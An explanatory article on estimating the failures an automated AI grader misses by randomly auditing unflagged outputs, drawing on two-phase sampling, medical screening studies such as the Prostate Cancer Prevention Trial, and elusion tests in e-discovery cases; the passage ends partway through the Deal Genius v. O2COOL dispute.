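# Auditing the outputs a grader did not flag: double sampling, elusion tests and the estimation of missed failures

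## What an audit of unflagged outputs measures

Many AI systems produce more text, code and images than people can review, so developers use a grader to flag failures, meaning outputs that are harmful or wrong. The grader is an automated classifier or a second language model. It flags some acceptable outputs and misses some failures. An audit of unflagged outputs estimates how many failures the grader missed. The auditor draws a random sample of these outputs and gives it to a slower, more reliable reviewer, usually a human expert. The auditor then scales up the number of failures found in the sample to estimate the total among all unflagged outputs.

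Statisticians call this two-phase or double sampling. Every item gets a cheap, fallible label, and a random subsample also gets an expensive label, the gold standard, which is treated as the truth. The method predates language models. Medical researchers use it to evaluate screening tests, and lawyers use it in electronic discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when one side searches its email and files for documents the other side has requested.

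### Caught and missed failures

Suppose a grader screens 1,000,000 AI outputs and flags 1,000. Experts review all 1,000 and confirm 800 as failures; the other 200 are false alarms. The 999,000 unflagged outputs contain 200 more failures, which nobody has seen.

| | True failure | Not a failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 (caught) | 200 (false alarms) | 1,000 |
| Unflagged | 200 (missed) | 998,800 | 999,000 |
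| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The rates used in auditing are all ratios of numbers in this table.

| Rate | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (prevalence) | true failures ÷ all outputs | 0.1% |
| Precision | caught failures ÷ flagged outputs | 80% |
| Recall (sensitivity) | caught failures ÷ all true failures | 80% |
| Miss rate | missed failures ÷ all true failures | 20% |
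| Elusion rate | missed failures ÷ unflagged outputs | 0.02% |

Precision and recall both happen to be 80% in this example. Precision depends only on the flagged row, while recall also depends on the number of failures in the unflagged row.

A count of confirmed failures is always too low unless the grader misses nothing. In the example it is 800, and the true total is 1,000. The raw number of flags can be too low, too high or correct. In the example it equals the true total because the 200 false alarms offset the 200 misses. If the next million outputs contained 3,000 failures, the same grader would catch about 2,400 and raise about 200 false alarms, for a total of about 2,600 flags. If they contained only 100 failures, it would raise about 280 flags. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) makes the general point that when a language model is used as a grader and is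 imperfect, the raw rate is a biased estimate of the true rate.

A complete review of the 1,000 flagged outputs fills in the top row of the table but not the bottom row, so the total number of failures could be anywhere from 800 to 999,800, and the grader's recall anywhere from 100% down to 0.08%. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, call such limits identification bounds. They follow from the observed labels without any assumption about how the labeled outputs were chosen. Only labels on unflagged outputs can narrow them.

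People who see only the flagged documents tend to overestimate recall, the share of relevant documents that were found. In 1985 David Blair and M. E. Maron reported an experiment in which lawyers and paralegals searched documents about a train accident for 51 requests, continuing until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant ones. *Information Retrieval for E-Discovery* (Oard and Webber, 2013) recounts that the researchers then had the same lawyers judge a sample of the documents that the searches had not retrieved. Recall turned out to be about 20%, although precision was 79%. In *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, Grossman and Cormack (2020) conclude that people often mistake high precision for a sign of high recall. They also cite a 2009 experiment in which most participants thought they had found 51–60% of the relevant documents when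 average recall was 7%.

Recent studies that use automated labels often check only the flagged outputs, and they acknowledge this limit. *Emergence World* (2026), which presents a platform for testing groups of AI agents over long periods, used a language model to flag the agents' rule violations and then audited those flags. The audit established precision, so the paper treats its violation counts as lower bounds. *Who Gets Heeded?* (2026), a study of how the US Environmental Protection Agency responds to public comments on its rules, considered only candidate matches that scored above a preliminary threshold. It reports that recall was not measured and that a sample from below the threshold would bound it.

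### From elusion rate to miss rate

An audit of unflagged outputs measures the elusion rate directly. Recall is harder to measure, because nobody can draw a random sample of true failures without first knowing which outputs they are. The way round this is to turn the elusion rate into a count:

missed failures = elusion rate × number of unflagged outputs

In the example, 0.02002% of 999,000 is 200. The miss rate then follows from the number missed and the number caught:

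miss rate = missed ÷ (missed + caught) = 200 ÷ (200 + 800) = 20%

Recall is one minus the share of failures that were missed, or 80%. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, writes recall in the equivalent form 1 ÷ (1 + missed ÷ caught), which shows that it depends only on the ratio of missed to caught failures.

An elusion rate can therefore mislead when it is reported without the number of failures caught. Suppose a worse grader also flags 1,000 outputs, of which only 20 are true failures, and its 999,000 unflagged outputs again contain 200 failures. Its elusion rate is the same 0.02%, but its miss rate is 200 ÷ 220, or about 91%. The two graders have identical elusion rates, although the first catches four failures in five and the second catches one in eleven.

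Grossman and Cormack consider a search that returns nothing. If 1% of the documents in a collection are relevant, this search has an elusion rate of 1%, a figure that practitioners commonly offer as evidence of a thorough review. Grossman and Cormack write, "By itself, elusion conveys no useful information". In the running example, a grader that flagged nothing would have an elusion rate of 0.1% and would label 99.9% of outputs correctly, compared with 99.96% for the grader that catches 800 failures. A later section discusses *Deal Genius v. O2COOL*, a legal dispute over an elusion test.

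The elusion rate also depends on how much harmless material is in the pool. Adding nine million harmless outputs, all of which the grader correctly passes, lowers the elusion rate from 0.02% to 0.002%, even though the grader still misses the same 200 of 1,000 failures. Oard and Webber raise this objection about document collections, where elusion varies with how selectively the documents were gathered before the search. A developer comparing elusion rates between two products, or between two months with different traffic, has the same problem.

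### Random samples and upper bounds

In a simple random sample of *n* outputs, every possible set of *n* has the same chance of selection. The share of failures in such a sample is an unbiased estimate of the elusion rate, meaning it would be right on average over many samples, though any single sample may be well off. Suppose the auditor draws 5,000 of the 999,000 unflagged outputs. Each sampled output stands for about 200 unflagged ones, so one true failure in the sample gives an estimate of about 200 missed failures, which is correct. Two would give an estimate of about 400, and none would give an estimate of zero. The sample would contain exactly one failure only about 37% of the time, and it would contain none just as often.

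Webber warns that finding no misses in a small sample gives a misleading impression of perfect recall. He adds that people who evaluate their own search by the point estimate alone have a perverse incentive to keep the sample small, since a smaller sample is less likely to reveal something they missed. An upper confidence bound on the number of misses removes that incentive, because when no misses are found, a smaller sample gives a higher bound.

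The one-sided 95% upper bound is the highest elusion rate at which an audit would have at least a 5% chance of finding so few failures. If an auditor checks 300 unflagged outputs and finds no failures, the bound is about 1%. At a true elusion rate of 1%, each output would have a 99% chance of being harmless, so the chance that all 300 were harmless would be 0.99 to the power 300, or 4.9%. At any higher rate, that chance would be smaller. The auditor therefore reports that the elusion rate is at most about 1%. The 95% describes the procedure, which would set the bound at or above the true rate in at least 95% of repeated audits.

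For a sample without finds there is a shortcut. The bound is the rate *p* at which the chance of a clean sample is exactly 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is close to 3 ÷ *n*, which is the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a note for surgeons, takes the rule from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. He objected to the habit of calling a technique safe because nothing had yet gone wrong with it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples above 30. At 30, the rule gives 10% and the exact answer is 9.5%, and the gap shrinks as the sample grows.

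The rule bounds the elusion rate, and the auditor still has to convert that bound into a miss rate. In the running example, an elusion rate of 1% across 999,000 unflagged outputs would mean 9,990 missed failures. The grader caught 800, so the miss rate could be as high as about 93%. An auditor with 300 clean results has learned almost nothing about recall. A later section covers how many audits would be enough.

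Published upper bounds for samples with no finds are sometimes higher than the rule of three gives. Grossman and Cormack state that no finds in 1,600 documents limits the elusion rate to 0.23%, while 3 ÷ 1,600 is 0.19%. The difference comes from using a two-sided 95% interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. As GraphPad's *The meaning of 95% confidence when the numerator is zero* explains, a rate cannot fall below zero, so with no finds the lower end needs no allowance. The upper end is then a 97.5% bound, at about 3.7 ÷ *n*.

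When an audit does find mistakes, the auditor needs the exact binomial calculation. For example, *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a literature review that used a language model to exclude irrelevant papers, rechecked 207 of the exclusions and found one mistake, a rate of 0.48% with a two-sided 95% interval from 0.01% to 2.66%. (A one-sided 95% upper bound would be about 2.3%.) Applied to the remaining 1,860 exclusions, this rate gives about nine wrongly excluded papers, with a range from zero to about 50. Roughly half of the papers that reached full-text review had proved eligible, so the review estimates that it lost about four studies. In the worst case, four more studies would be enough to overturn one of its findings, which rests on a narrow majority of 42 studies out of 83.

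### Conditions of a valid audit

These calculations assume that every unflagged output had a known, nonzero chance of selection, called its draw probability. The chances need not be equal. An auditor might examine one in 10 of the 10,000 unflagged outputs that came closest to being flagged, and one in 1,000 of the remaining 989,000. Each failure found in the small group then counts as 10, and each one found in the large group counts as 1,000. If the auditor finds eight failures in the small group and none in the large group, the weighted estimate is 80 missed failures. Pooling the 1,989 results without these weights would give an estimate of about 4,000. The weighted estimate still needs an upper bound because, by the rule of three, the large group could still contain about 3,000 failures even though all 989 outputs audited there were clean.

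When auditors choose outputs because they looked suspicious or because users complained, the probability of selecting each output is unknown, so no weighting can correct the sample. Choi and colleagues make a related point about a model's stated confidence in its answers. An evaluator can group outputs by confidence even when the confidence figures are wrong, provided that the evaluator samples at random within each group and weights the groups by size. An evaluator who simply concentrates on low-confidence answers will under-represent the errors that the model made confidently.

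Outputs that have no chance of being selected for an audit are easy to overlook. In *Emergence World*, technical failures caused whole batches of 50 actions to default to "non-violation", up to 200 actions in each of two runs. Those actions count as unflagged although the grader never judged them, and an auditor who sampled only from completed judgments would leave them out. A filter that decides which outputs reach the grader creates a larger gap, because the outputs it rejects are never judged either. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (Grossman and Cormack, 2021) describes a document review in which a keyword search finds 70% of the relevant documents, software finds 80% of those, and human reviewers recognise 75% of the ones the software found, for an overall recall of 42%. An audit of only the documents the software rejected would miss most of the 58% that were lost.

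The auditor also has to fix the sampling plan before seeing any results. Suppose an auditor draws 300 outputs, discards the batch if it contains a failure, and repeats this until a batch contains none. If the true elusion rate is 1%, the auditor has about an even chance of getting a clean batch within fourteen attempts, and could then claim a bound that the discarded batches contradict. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) permits an auditor to choose the next item, or to stop, based on earlier labels, but only under a rule that is stated in advance and has already been proved valid.

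Reviewers should not know what the grader decided. Grossman and Cormack call blinding essential and cite experiments in which knowing a document's origin, or even the order of presentation, influenced the judgments of well-motivated reviewers. Their later article compares unblinded reviewers to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its questioner. They argue that if reviewers know or can guess the earlier label, nobody can bound the resulting error. Their remedy is to shuffle samples of flagged and unflagged items together before review. Shuffling also holds missed and caught failures to the same standard. The miss rate would be distorted if a strict reviewer counted the missed failures and a lenient reviewer counted the caught ones.

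Finally, the gold standard must be close to the truth, especially when failures are rare. A reviewer might recognise every real failure but wrongly mark one harmless output in 1,000 as a failure. Across all 999,000 unflagged outputs, that reviewer would report the 200 real failures and about 999 false ones, raising the estimated miss rate from 20% to 60%. A reviewer who instead overlooked one real failure in ten would report 180 missed failures rather than 200, a much smaller error. Oard and Webber explain that when nearly everything in the pool is harmless, even a low false-positive rate biases the estimate strongly upward.

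Experts are often less reliable than the reviewer in that calculation. If one expert assessed an entire document collection and a second expert's judgments served as the gold standard, Grossman and Cormack would expect the first to score about 65% on both recall and precision. Oard and Webber add that the same person may judge the same document differently on different days. Because the first reviewer finds few failures, a second expert can recheck them all quickly and remove most of the false ones. The second expert can find failures that the first reviewer overlooked only by also rereading some of the outputs the first one passed.

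## Medical screening: gold-standard tests for people who screened negative

In medicine the grader is a screening test, such as a blood test or a questionnaire, and the gold standard is a definitive examination, such as a biopsy. Auditing people who screened negative costs money and puts mostly healthy people through an unpleasant procedure.

### From Neyman to Tenenbein

The theory began with household surveys. In 1938 the statistician Jerzy Neyman considered quantities that are expensive to measure, such as what a family spends on food, which took a long interview to establish. His design puts a cheap, related question to a large sample of families, sorts them into strata by their answers, and interviews a small random sample from each stratum. The large sample gives the size of each stratum and the interviews give the average within it. In his published lectures, Neyman (1952) called this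 the Friedman-Wilcox method, after the two people who had brought him the problem. (In factories, "double sampling" means something else: drawing a second sample from a batch when the first is inconclusive.)

In 1970 Aaron Tenenbein adapted the idea to yes-or-no labels that are sometimes wrong. Correcting the raw proportion of positive labels requires both the false-positive and the false-negative rate. Evans, Guttman and colleagues explain in *Bayesian Analysis of Binary Data Subject to Misclassification* that Tenenbein's design obtains both rates from a subsample. All *N* units get the cheap, error-prone label, and a random *n* of them also get the true one.

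Suppose 10,000 people take a cheap test, which flags 1,200 of them, and a random 1,000 of the 10,000 also have the definitive examination.

| | Ill (subsample) | Healthy (subsample) | Subsample total | All people tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 20 | 100 | 1,200 |
| Unflagged | 18 | 882 | 900 | 8,800 |
| Total | 98 | 902 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

Tenenbein's estimator applies the rates from the subsample to the full counts. In the subsample, 80% of flagged people were ill, so the 1,200 flagged people include about 960 cases. The elusion rate was 18 in 900, or 2%, so the 8,800 unflagged people include about 176. The estimated total is 1,136 cases, a prevalence of 11.4%. The cheap test alone would give 12%, and the subsample alone 9.8%, because it happened to contain a smaller share of flagged people than the population does. The test's estimated sensitivity is 960 ÷ 1,136, or 85%.

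For large samples, the variance of the estimated prevalence *p* is approximately:

variance = *p*(1 − *p*) × [(1 − *K*) ÷ *n* + *K* ÷ *N*]

*K* is the squared correlation between the cheap label and the true one. The variance ranges from that of *n* true labels, when the cheap label is worthless (*K* = 0), to that of *N* true labels, when it is perfect (*K* = 1). In the example, *K* is about 0.64, which gives a standard error of 0.65 percentage points. The 1,000 definitive examinations alone would have given about 1.0 point, and matching the two-phase result without the cheap test would have taken about 2,350 of them.

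The best ratio of *n* to *N* follows from minimising this variance for a fixed budget:

*n* ÷ *N* = √[(1 − *K*) ÷ *K* × (cost of a cheap label ÷ cost of a true label)]

| | True label costs 10 times as much | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| *K* = 0.25 | 55% | 17% | 5.5% |
| *K* = 0.64 | 24% | 7.5% | 2.4% |
| *K* = 0.90 | 11% | 3.3% | 1.1% |

Whether cheap labels are worth buying depends on *K* and on how much more a true label costs. When *K* is 0.25 and a true label costs ten times as much as a cheap one, spending the whole budget on true labels gives a variance about 5% lower than the best two-phase design. When *K* is 0.64 and a true label costs 100 times as much, the two-phase design has less than half the variance of using true labels alone. A developer whose grader already labels every output has paid for the cheap labels and needs to choose only *n*.

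When failures are rare, *K* is close to precision times recall, so the grader in the running example, with 80% precision and 80% recall, also has a *K* of 0.64. A simple random subsample still works poorly for this grader. Among 5,000 outputs drawn from the full million, an auditor would expect only five failures, four flagged and one unflagged, and the standard error would be about 27% of the estimated number of failures. Neyman's design allows a different sampling rate in each stratum. Reviewing all 1,000 flagged outputs and 4,000 unflagged ones also takes 5,000 reviews, but it lowers the standard error to about 22%. Both figures are rough because each sample would contain, on average, only about one missed failure.

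Some projects also have an intermediate label. Erdem (1984), in *Three Phase Sampling for Misclassified Binary Data*, adds a third phase for cases like crop surveys, where satellite images cover a large sample of locations, aerial photographs cover some of those, and inspectors on the ground check fewer still. His method assumes that the two fallible labels err independently at any given location. He also advises collecting the fallible labels before the true ones, because adjusting a fallible label to match the true one would exaggerate its accuracy.

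### Verification bias

Tenenbein's subsample is random, but in ordinary medical practice most people who get the definitive examination screened positive. An estimate of sensitivity based only on examined people is then too high. Epidemiologists call this verification bias.

*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) illustrates verification bias with a hypothetical cancer scan. Of 500 patients, 100 have an abnormal scan. Doctors biopsy 75 of them and find cancer in 50. They also biopsy 40 of the 400 patients with a normal scan and find cancer in five. Among biopsied patients, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, an apparent sensitivity of 91%. But three-quarters of the patients with abnormal scans had a biopsy, compared with a tenth of those with normal scans, so missed cancers are badly under-represented among the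 biopsied patients.

Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. It assumes that among patients with the same test result, those biopsied are representative of the rest. Two-thirds of the biopsied patients with abnormal scans had cancer, so all 100 patients with abnormal scans would include about 67 cases. One in eight of the biopsied patients with normal scans had cancer, so all 400 with normal scans would include 50. The correction lowers sensitivity to 67 ÷ 117, or 57%, and raises specificity, the share of healthy people who test negative, from 58% to 91%.

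Inverse-probability weighting, described earlier for unequal draw probabilities, gives the same answer. Patients with abnormal scans had a 75% chance of a biopsy, so each one biopsied counts as 1 ÷ 0.75, or 1.33, patients. Patients with normal scans had a 10% chance, so each one biopsied counts as 10. The 50 caught cancers therefore become 67, and the five missed ones become 50.

Weighting makes it easier to see what happens when something besides the scan influenced who had a biopsy. Suppose 100 of the 400 patients with normal scans had symptoms, and doctors biopsied 30 of those 100 and 10 of the other 300. Each cancer found by these biopsies should count as 3.3 if the patient had symptoms and as 30 if not. If all five cancers found were in patients with symptoms, the scan missed about 17 cancers rather than 50, and its sensitivity is 80% rather than 57%. The Begg-Greenes calculation would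 be wrong here unless the analyst knew about the symptoms and applied it separately to each group.

### Estimates that depend on a few missed cases

The correction removes the bias, but the corrected estimate can depend on one or two patients. Cronin and Vickers varied the number of cancers found among the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans and held everything else fixed.

| Cancers found in 40 biopsies | Estimated missed cancers among 400 | Corrected sensitivity |
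|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 57% |
| 4 | 40 | 63% |
| 3 | 30 | 69% |
| 2 | 20 | 77% |
| 1 | 10 | 87% |
| 0 | 0 | 100% |

In a study of 500 people, if one patient's result changes so that the number of missed cancers falls from two to one, the estimated sensitivity rises by ten points. Chance alone could easily produce a larger change, because the 95% interval for five finds in 40 is 4% to 27%.

With no cancers found in 40 biopsies, an upper confidence bound on the elusion rate is more informative than the corrected sensitivity of 100%. The bound is 7.2%, or about 29 missed cancers among the 400 patients. If the count of 67 caught cancers is treated as exact, this corresponds to a lower bound of about 70% on the scan's sensitivity.

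Cronin and Vickers then simulated a screening study of 5,000 people, 10% of them ill. They measured the test by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen ill person scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect; the test's true AUC was 0.75. They gave the gold standard to about 10% of the people, favouring high scorers as doctors would, and applied the correction. In five repetitions on the same 5,000 people, the corrected AUC ranged from 0.55 (nearly useless) to 0.85 (very good).

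The corrected estimates averaged 0.758 over 2,000 repetitions, so the correction worked on average. But the middle 95% of them ranged from 0.577 to 0.860, about the same spread as in a fully verified study of 100 people. The nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 77% of the time. They were computed by bootstrapping, which redraws samples from the data already collected, so if those data contain no missed cases, no redrawn sample will contain any.

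The intervals could still be unreliable when most people were verified. In the simulation, they contained the true value only 67% of the time when 60% of people received the gold-standard test but almost none of the lowest scorers did. Coverage was 93% when only 10% were verified but they were spread more evenly across the scores.

Published studies have the same weakness. In one, 435 women had a test for human papillomavirus, the main cause of cervical cancer, and 122 of them also had a colposcopy, a close examination of the cervix. The reported corrected sensitivity was 100%, but Cronin and Vickers calculate that a single missed case would have reduced it to 70%. The estimate from a heart-imaging study of 14,273 patients was much more stable because the study had found 32 missed cases. Its corrected sensitivity was 65%, and would have been 68% with 25 missed cases or 62% with 40.

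Cronin and Vickers also re-examined a 2003 study of the PSA test, which measures a protein in the blood that tends to rise with prostate cancer. That study had biopsy results for 705 of 6,691 men. For men under 60, its results implied that no cancer had been found at PSA levels below 0.9 nanograms per millilitre, and the corrected AUC was 0.86. One cancer among the roughly 2,300 men in that range would have lowered the AUC to 0.78. Using data from a trial that biopsied men whatever their PSA level, they estimate that there were well over 100 cancers among these men.

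### The Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial

That trial tested whether the drug finasteride prevents prostate cancer. It enrolled 18,882 healthy men aged 55 or older, all with a PSA level of 3.0 ng/ml or lower and a normal rectal examination. They had both tests every year, and doctors recommended a biopsy if the PSA level exceeded 4.0 or the examination was abnormal. After seven years the trial also offered a biopsy to men whose results had stayed normal. Finasteride lowers PSA, so the evidence about the test comes from the placebo group of 9,459 men.

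In that group, 2,950 men who had never had a PSA level above 4.0 or an abnormal examination underwent the final biopsy. Doctors found cancer in 449 of them, an elusion rate of 15.2%. The rate rose with the PSA level.

| PSA level (ng/ml) | Share with cancer on biopsy |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.5 | 6.6% |
| 0.6–1.0 | 10.1% |
| 1.1–2.0 | 17.0% |
| 2.1–3.0 | 23.9% |
| 3.1–4.0 | 26.9% |

Even in the lowest PSA band, some men had cancer. Mayor, in *Study highlights insensitivity of PSA screening*, reports that the researchers later concluded that no PSA cut-off has zero risk below it. However, only 67 of the 449 missed cancers (15%) were high-grade, the more aggressive kind. A count of missed cases is therefore a poor measure of harm unless the reviewers also record severity.

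*Operating characteristics of prostate-specific antigen in men with an initial PSA level* (2005) estimated the PSA test's sensitivity using 8,575 men from the trial's placebo group. Biopsies found cancer in 1,225 of the 5,587 men who had at least one. At a cut-off of 4.1 ng/ml, the test had a sensitivity of 20.5% and a specificity of 93.8%, so it caught about 250 of the 1,225 cancers. Lowering the cut-off to 1.1 ng/ml raised sensitivity to 83.4% but cut specificity to 38.9%.

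About 35% of the men in that analysis had no biopsy. *A tale of two trials*, a review of this trial and a similar one, reports that 22.8% of the placebo group declined the final biopsy and that others had died or dropped out. (The review's percentages do not match its counts. It gives the share of placebo men left out of the final analysis as 42.4%, but 3,016 of 8,158 is 37%.) If the reasons for missing a biopsy were unrelated to PSA or cancer, the missing biopsies make the estimate less precise but do not bias it.

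But a high PSA result was a reason for a biopsy, so most of the men who had no biopsy may have had low PSA. If all of them did, and they had cancer as often as the biopsied men below the cut-off (about 19%), the test missed some 575 more cancers and its sensitivity was about 14%. If they had cancer half as often, its sensitivity was about 17%. Weighting by PSA level can correct for differences in PSA between men who had a biopsy and men who did not, but not for any unknown difference in health between men at the same PSA level who accepted a biopsy and those who declined. Audits of AI outputs have the same problem if reviewers skip some of the sampled outputs because they are too long, too technical or too disturbing.

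### Two-phase prevalence surveys

Psychiatric researchers often use two-phase sampling to estimate how common a disorder is, because a diagnostic interview takes much longer than a questionnaire. The Great Smoky Mountains Study followed children in western North Carolina who were 9, 11 or 13 at the start. Parents answered a screening questionnaire about their child's behaviour. The researchers then sought interviews with all the children who scored above a cut-off, about a quarter of the total, and with a random tenth of the rest. Each interviewed child therefore has a weight of 1 if they scored above the cut-off and 10 if they did not, before any adjustment for families who refused.

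Suppose researchers screen 1,000 children and use these sampling rates. They interview all 250 high scorers and find 20 with depression, then interview 75 of the 750 low scorers and find two. The weighted estimate is 20 + (2 × 10) = 40 cases, a prevalence of 4%, compared with 6.8% without the weights. Half of the weighted total comes from two interviews, so a third case among the low scorers interviewed would raise the estimate to 5%.

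*Estimating Disease Prevalence in Two-Phase Studies* (Alonzo, Pepe and Lumley, 2003) used theory and simulation to compare the bias and efficiency of several estimators (a more efficient estimator has a smaller variance for the same data). Imputation fits a model of who is ill to the people who had the gold-standard test, then uses it to predict the probability of illness for everyone else. It makes good use of the screening data, but it is biased if the model is wrong. Inverse-probability weighting needs no such model, but it can be unstable when a few people have large weights, and it is biased if the assumed sampling probabilities are wrong.

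They recommend what statisticians call the semiparametric efficient estimator, which combines the two:

estimated cases = sum of predictions for everyone + weighted sum of (true label − prediction) for those with the gold standard

Suppose a model predicts 100 cases among 1,000 people, and a random 50 of them receive the gold-standard test. If the model predicted five cases among those 50 and there were actually eight, it undercounted by three. Each tested person represents 20 people, so the correction is 60 and the estimate is 100 + 60 = 160. This estimator works if either the model or the sampling probabilities are right. Alonzo and Pepe found it more robust than the other estimators and about as efficient, and they applied it to depression in the Great Smoky Mountains data. An auditor who chooses outputs at random knows the sampling probabilities exactly, so a poor prediction model would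 make the estimate less precise but would not bias it in large samples.

### Imperfect or missing gold standards

All of these methods treat the definitive examination as the truth, but prostate biopsies miss many cancers. *Investigating the prostate specific antigen, body mass index and age relationship* cites a study of cadavers in which a 12-needle biopsy detected only 36–53% of all prostate cancers, although it detected 80% of the clinically significant ones and 85% of the large ones. If biopsies missed the same share of cancers at every PSA level, the trial would have underestimated prevalence without biasing its estimate of the PSA test's sensitivity. If the small cancers that biopsies miss are also less likely to raise PSA, the test and the biopsy tend to miss the same cancers, and the estimated sensitivity is too high.

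The same thing can happen when a human reviewer and a grader miss the same subtle failures. In the running example, suppose the reviewer recognises all 800 caught failures but only half of the 200 missed ones. Even a review of every output would then put the grader's recall at 89% instead of the true 80%, so a larger audit would not correct the error.

Without a gold standard, a single fallible label is not enough to determine the prevalence. A test that flags 12% of people is consistent with a prevalence of 12% and no errors, or with a prevalence of 30% and a test that misses 60% of cases and raises no false alarms. An analyst who knows both error rates from elsewhere can calculate the prevalence with the Rogan-Gladen correction, which a later section covers. Evans and colleagues instead put probability distributions on the unknown error rates and combine them with the data. With only one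 label per person, however, testing more people does not remove the ambiguity, and the estimate still depends on the chosen distributions.

Labels from several fallible raters are another proposed substitute for a gold-standard test. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, show why at least three raters are usually needed. Each rater has two unknown error rates, and the prevalence is also unknown. With two raters there are five unknowns, but the four possible combinations of their labels supply only three independent pieces of information. A third rater raises both numbers to seven.

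In their example, three experienced readers assessed the chest X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers for pleural thickening, a change in the lining of the lung. All three saw it in 34 men, none saw it in 1,513, and they disagreed about the other 145. The fitted model estimated prevalence at 5.4% and the readers' miss rates at 24%, 36% and 25%, with standard errors of 11 to 17 percentage points. Treating the majority opinion as the truth gave lower miss rates of 15%, 25% and 16%, because it counts a man as healthy if two or more readers missed his thickening.

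The model assumes that the readers' errors are independent among men with the same true condition. On that assumption, the estimated rates imply that there were only about two cases that all three readers missed. If some cases were hard for every reader, there could be many more among the 1,513 men whom nobody flagged, and this cannot be detected from three sets of labels alone. Walter and Irwig note that their results would also fit correlated errors between two of the readers.

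Bekmetjev, VanBruggen and colleagues (2012), in *Cost-Effectiveness of Reclassification Sampling for Prevalence Estimation*, need only two labels, which they get by applying the same imperfect test twice to some or all of the sample. They must also assume a known ratio between sensitivity and specificity. In many of the situations they examined, this method gave a more precise estimate than two-phase sampling for the same cost. In simulations that satisfied the assumptions, 98% of the average estimates fell within one percentage point of the true prevalence. However, an error of one percentage point is large when cases are rare. In the worst case, the average estimate was 3.0% when the true prevalence was 0.1%.

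The method also assumes that a person whom the test misclassified once is no more likely than anyone else to be misclassified again. An automated grader that always gives the same output the same label violates this completely. In the simplest version, where sensitivity and specificity are equal, the formula is:

sensitivity = [1 + √(1 − 2 × share of repeated cases with conflicting labels)] ÷ 2

A grader that repeats every mistake never produces conflicting labels, so the formula gives it a sensitivity of 100%, however many failures it misses.

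## An elusion test in court: Deal Genius v. O2COOL

In electronic discovery in an American lawsuit, the requesting party says which documents it wants and the producing party searches for them, usually with keywords or with software that predicts which documents are relevant (technology-assisted review, or TAR). The search acts as the grader. The null set is the documents the search did not return, plus any returned documents that the producing party's reviewers judged irrelevant.

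The requesting party never sees the null set, so the producing party has to audit its own search. It must hand over any relevant documents it finds, and a bad result may mean it has to pay for another search, so it has a reason to hope for a low count. Medical researchers who biopsy people with normal test results have no comparable incentive.

Herbert Roitblat, a psychologist who later developed search software, introduced the term "elusion" to electronic discovery in the 2000s. Lawyers call an audit of the null set an elusion test. The Sedona Conference, a legal institute whose publications US courts often cite, uses "elusion" in its glossary to mean the elusion rate defined earlier.

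### City of Rockford and the 2,400-document sample

In 2018 a federal court in Illinois had to decide whether a party that searched with keywords should run an elusion test, as parties using TAR already did. The city of Rockford was suing the drug company Mallinckrodt over the price of the drug Acthar. The two sides had agreed to use keywords but disagreed about what to do after the search. Mallinckrodt proposed further talks if the plaintiffs reasonably believed that some category of documents was missing. The plaintiffs wanted a random sample of the null set, large enough for 95% confidence and a 2% margin of error.

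In *Order Establishing Production Protocol for Electronically Stored Information* (2018), Magistrate Judge Iain Johnston of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois sided with the plaintiffs. He reasoned that every keyword search misses some relevant documents, and that a random sample of the null set can show how many. Federal rules require a lawyer to certify, after a reasonable inquiry, that a disclosure is complete, and Johnston considered the sample part of such an inquiry. The rules also limit discovery to what is proportional to the case. Mallinckrodt had objected to the expense without offering evidence of it, and Johnston expected the sample to be small compared with the stakes, since the case could lead to huge damages. He also said that parties and their lawyers sometimes "would rather not know" what a search missed, because the answer may cost them money.

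Johnston did not say what elusion rate would be acceptable. If the sample contained relevant documents, the two sides were to discuss whether to add keywords, and could return to court if they disagreed. One article he quoted called a rate below 5% reasonable. In the Deal Genius case five years later, the court's special master gave 2% as an example of a benchmark parties might choose. Both figures are far too lenient when relevant documents are rare. In Deal Genius, an elusion rate of 2% would have meant about 11,800 missed documents. The grader in the earlier example, which flags nothing and has an elusion rate of 0.1%, would pass either benchmark.

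The sample size that the plaintiffs proposed in *City of Rockford* is customary in electronic discovery. It comes from the standard formula for a simple random sample:

*n* = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.02² = 2,401

The 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence, and the 0.02 is the margin of error. The two 0.5s come from assuming that half of the null set is relevant, which requires the largest sample. The size of the null set makes little difference unless the set is small. A null set of 590,000 documents needs a sample of about 2,390, and one of 1,700 needs about 1,000.

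A margin of two percentage points is useful if the true rate is around 30%. If the rate is 0.1%, the margin extends from zero to 2.1%, or from no missed documents to about 12,400 in a null set of 590,000. The sample is more precise than that because the formula assumed the worst case. At a true rate of 0.1%, the margin of error is about 0.13 percentage points, still larger than the rate itself. The sample would contain 2.4 relevant documents on average, and none about 9% of the time. Estimating a rate of 0.1% to within a fifth of its value would take a sample of about 96,000 documents.

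### Two relevant documents in 2,397

Deal Genius and O2COOL disputed whether a patent was valid and whether Deal Genius had infringed it. O2COOL complained that Deal Genius had not handed over all the relevant email from five people's accounts. The court appointed Philip Favro, a lawyer who specialises in electronic discovery, as special master, an outside official who handles disputes on a judge's behalf. In January 2023, under an order that both sides had agreed to, Deal Genius had to redo its production for four sets of keywords and then run an elusion test. It also had to disclose the sizes of the null set and the sample, and the number of documents it produced from the sample.

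The redone searches led Deal Genius to produce 54 documents. Ten days later it reported that it had reviewed a sample of 2,397 documents from its null set of 590,706. Two of the sampled documents were relevant, an elusion rate of 0.083%.

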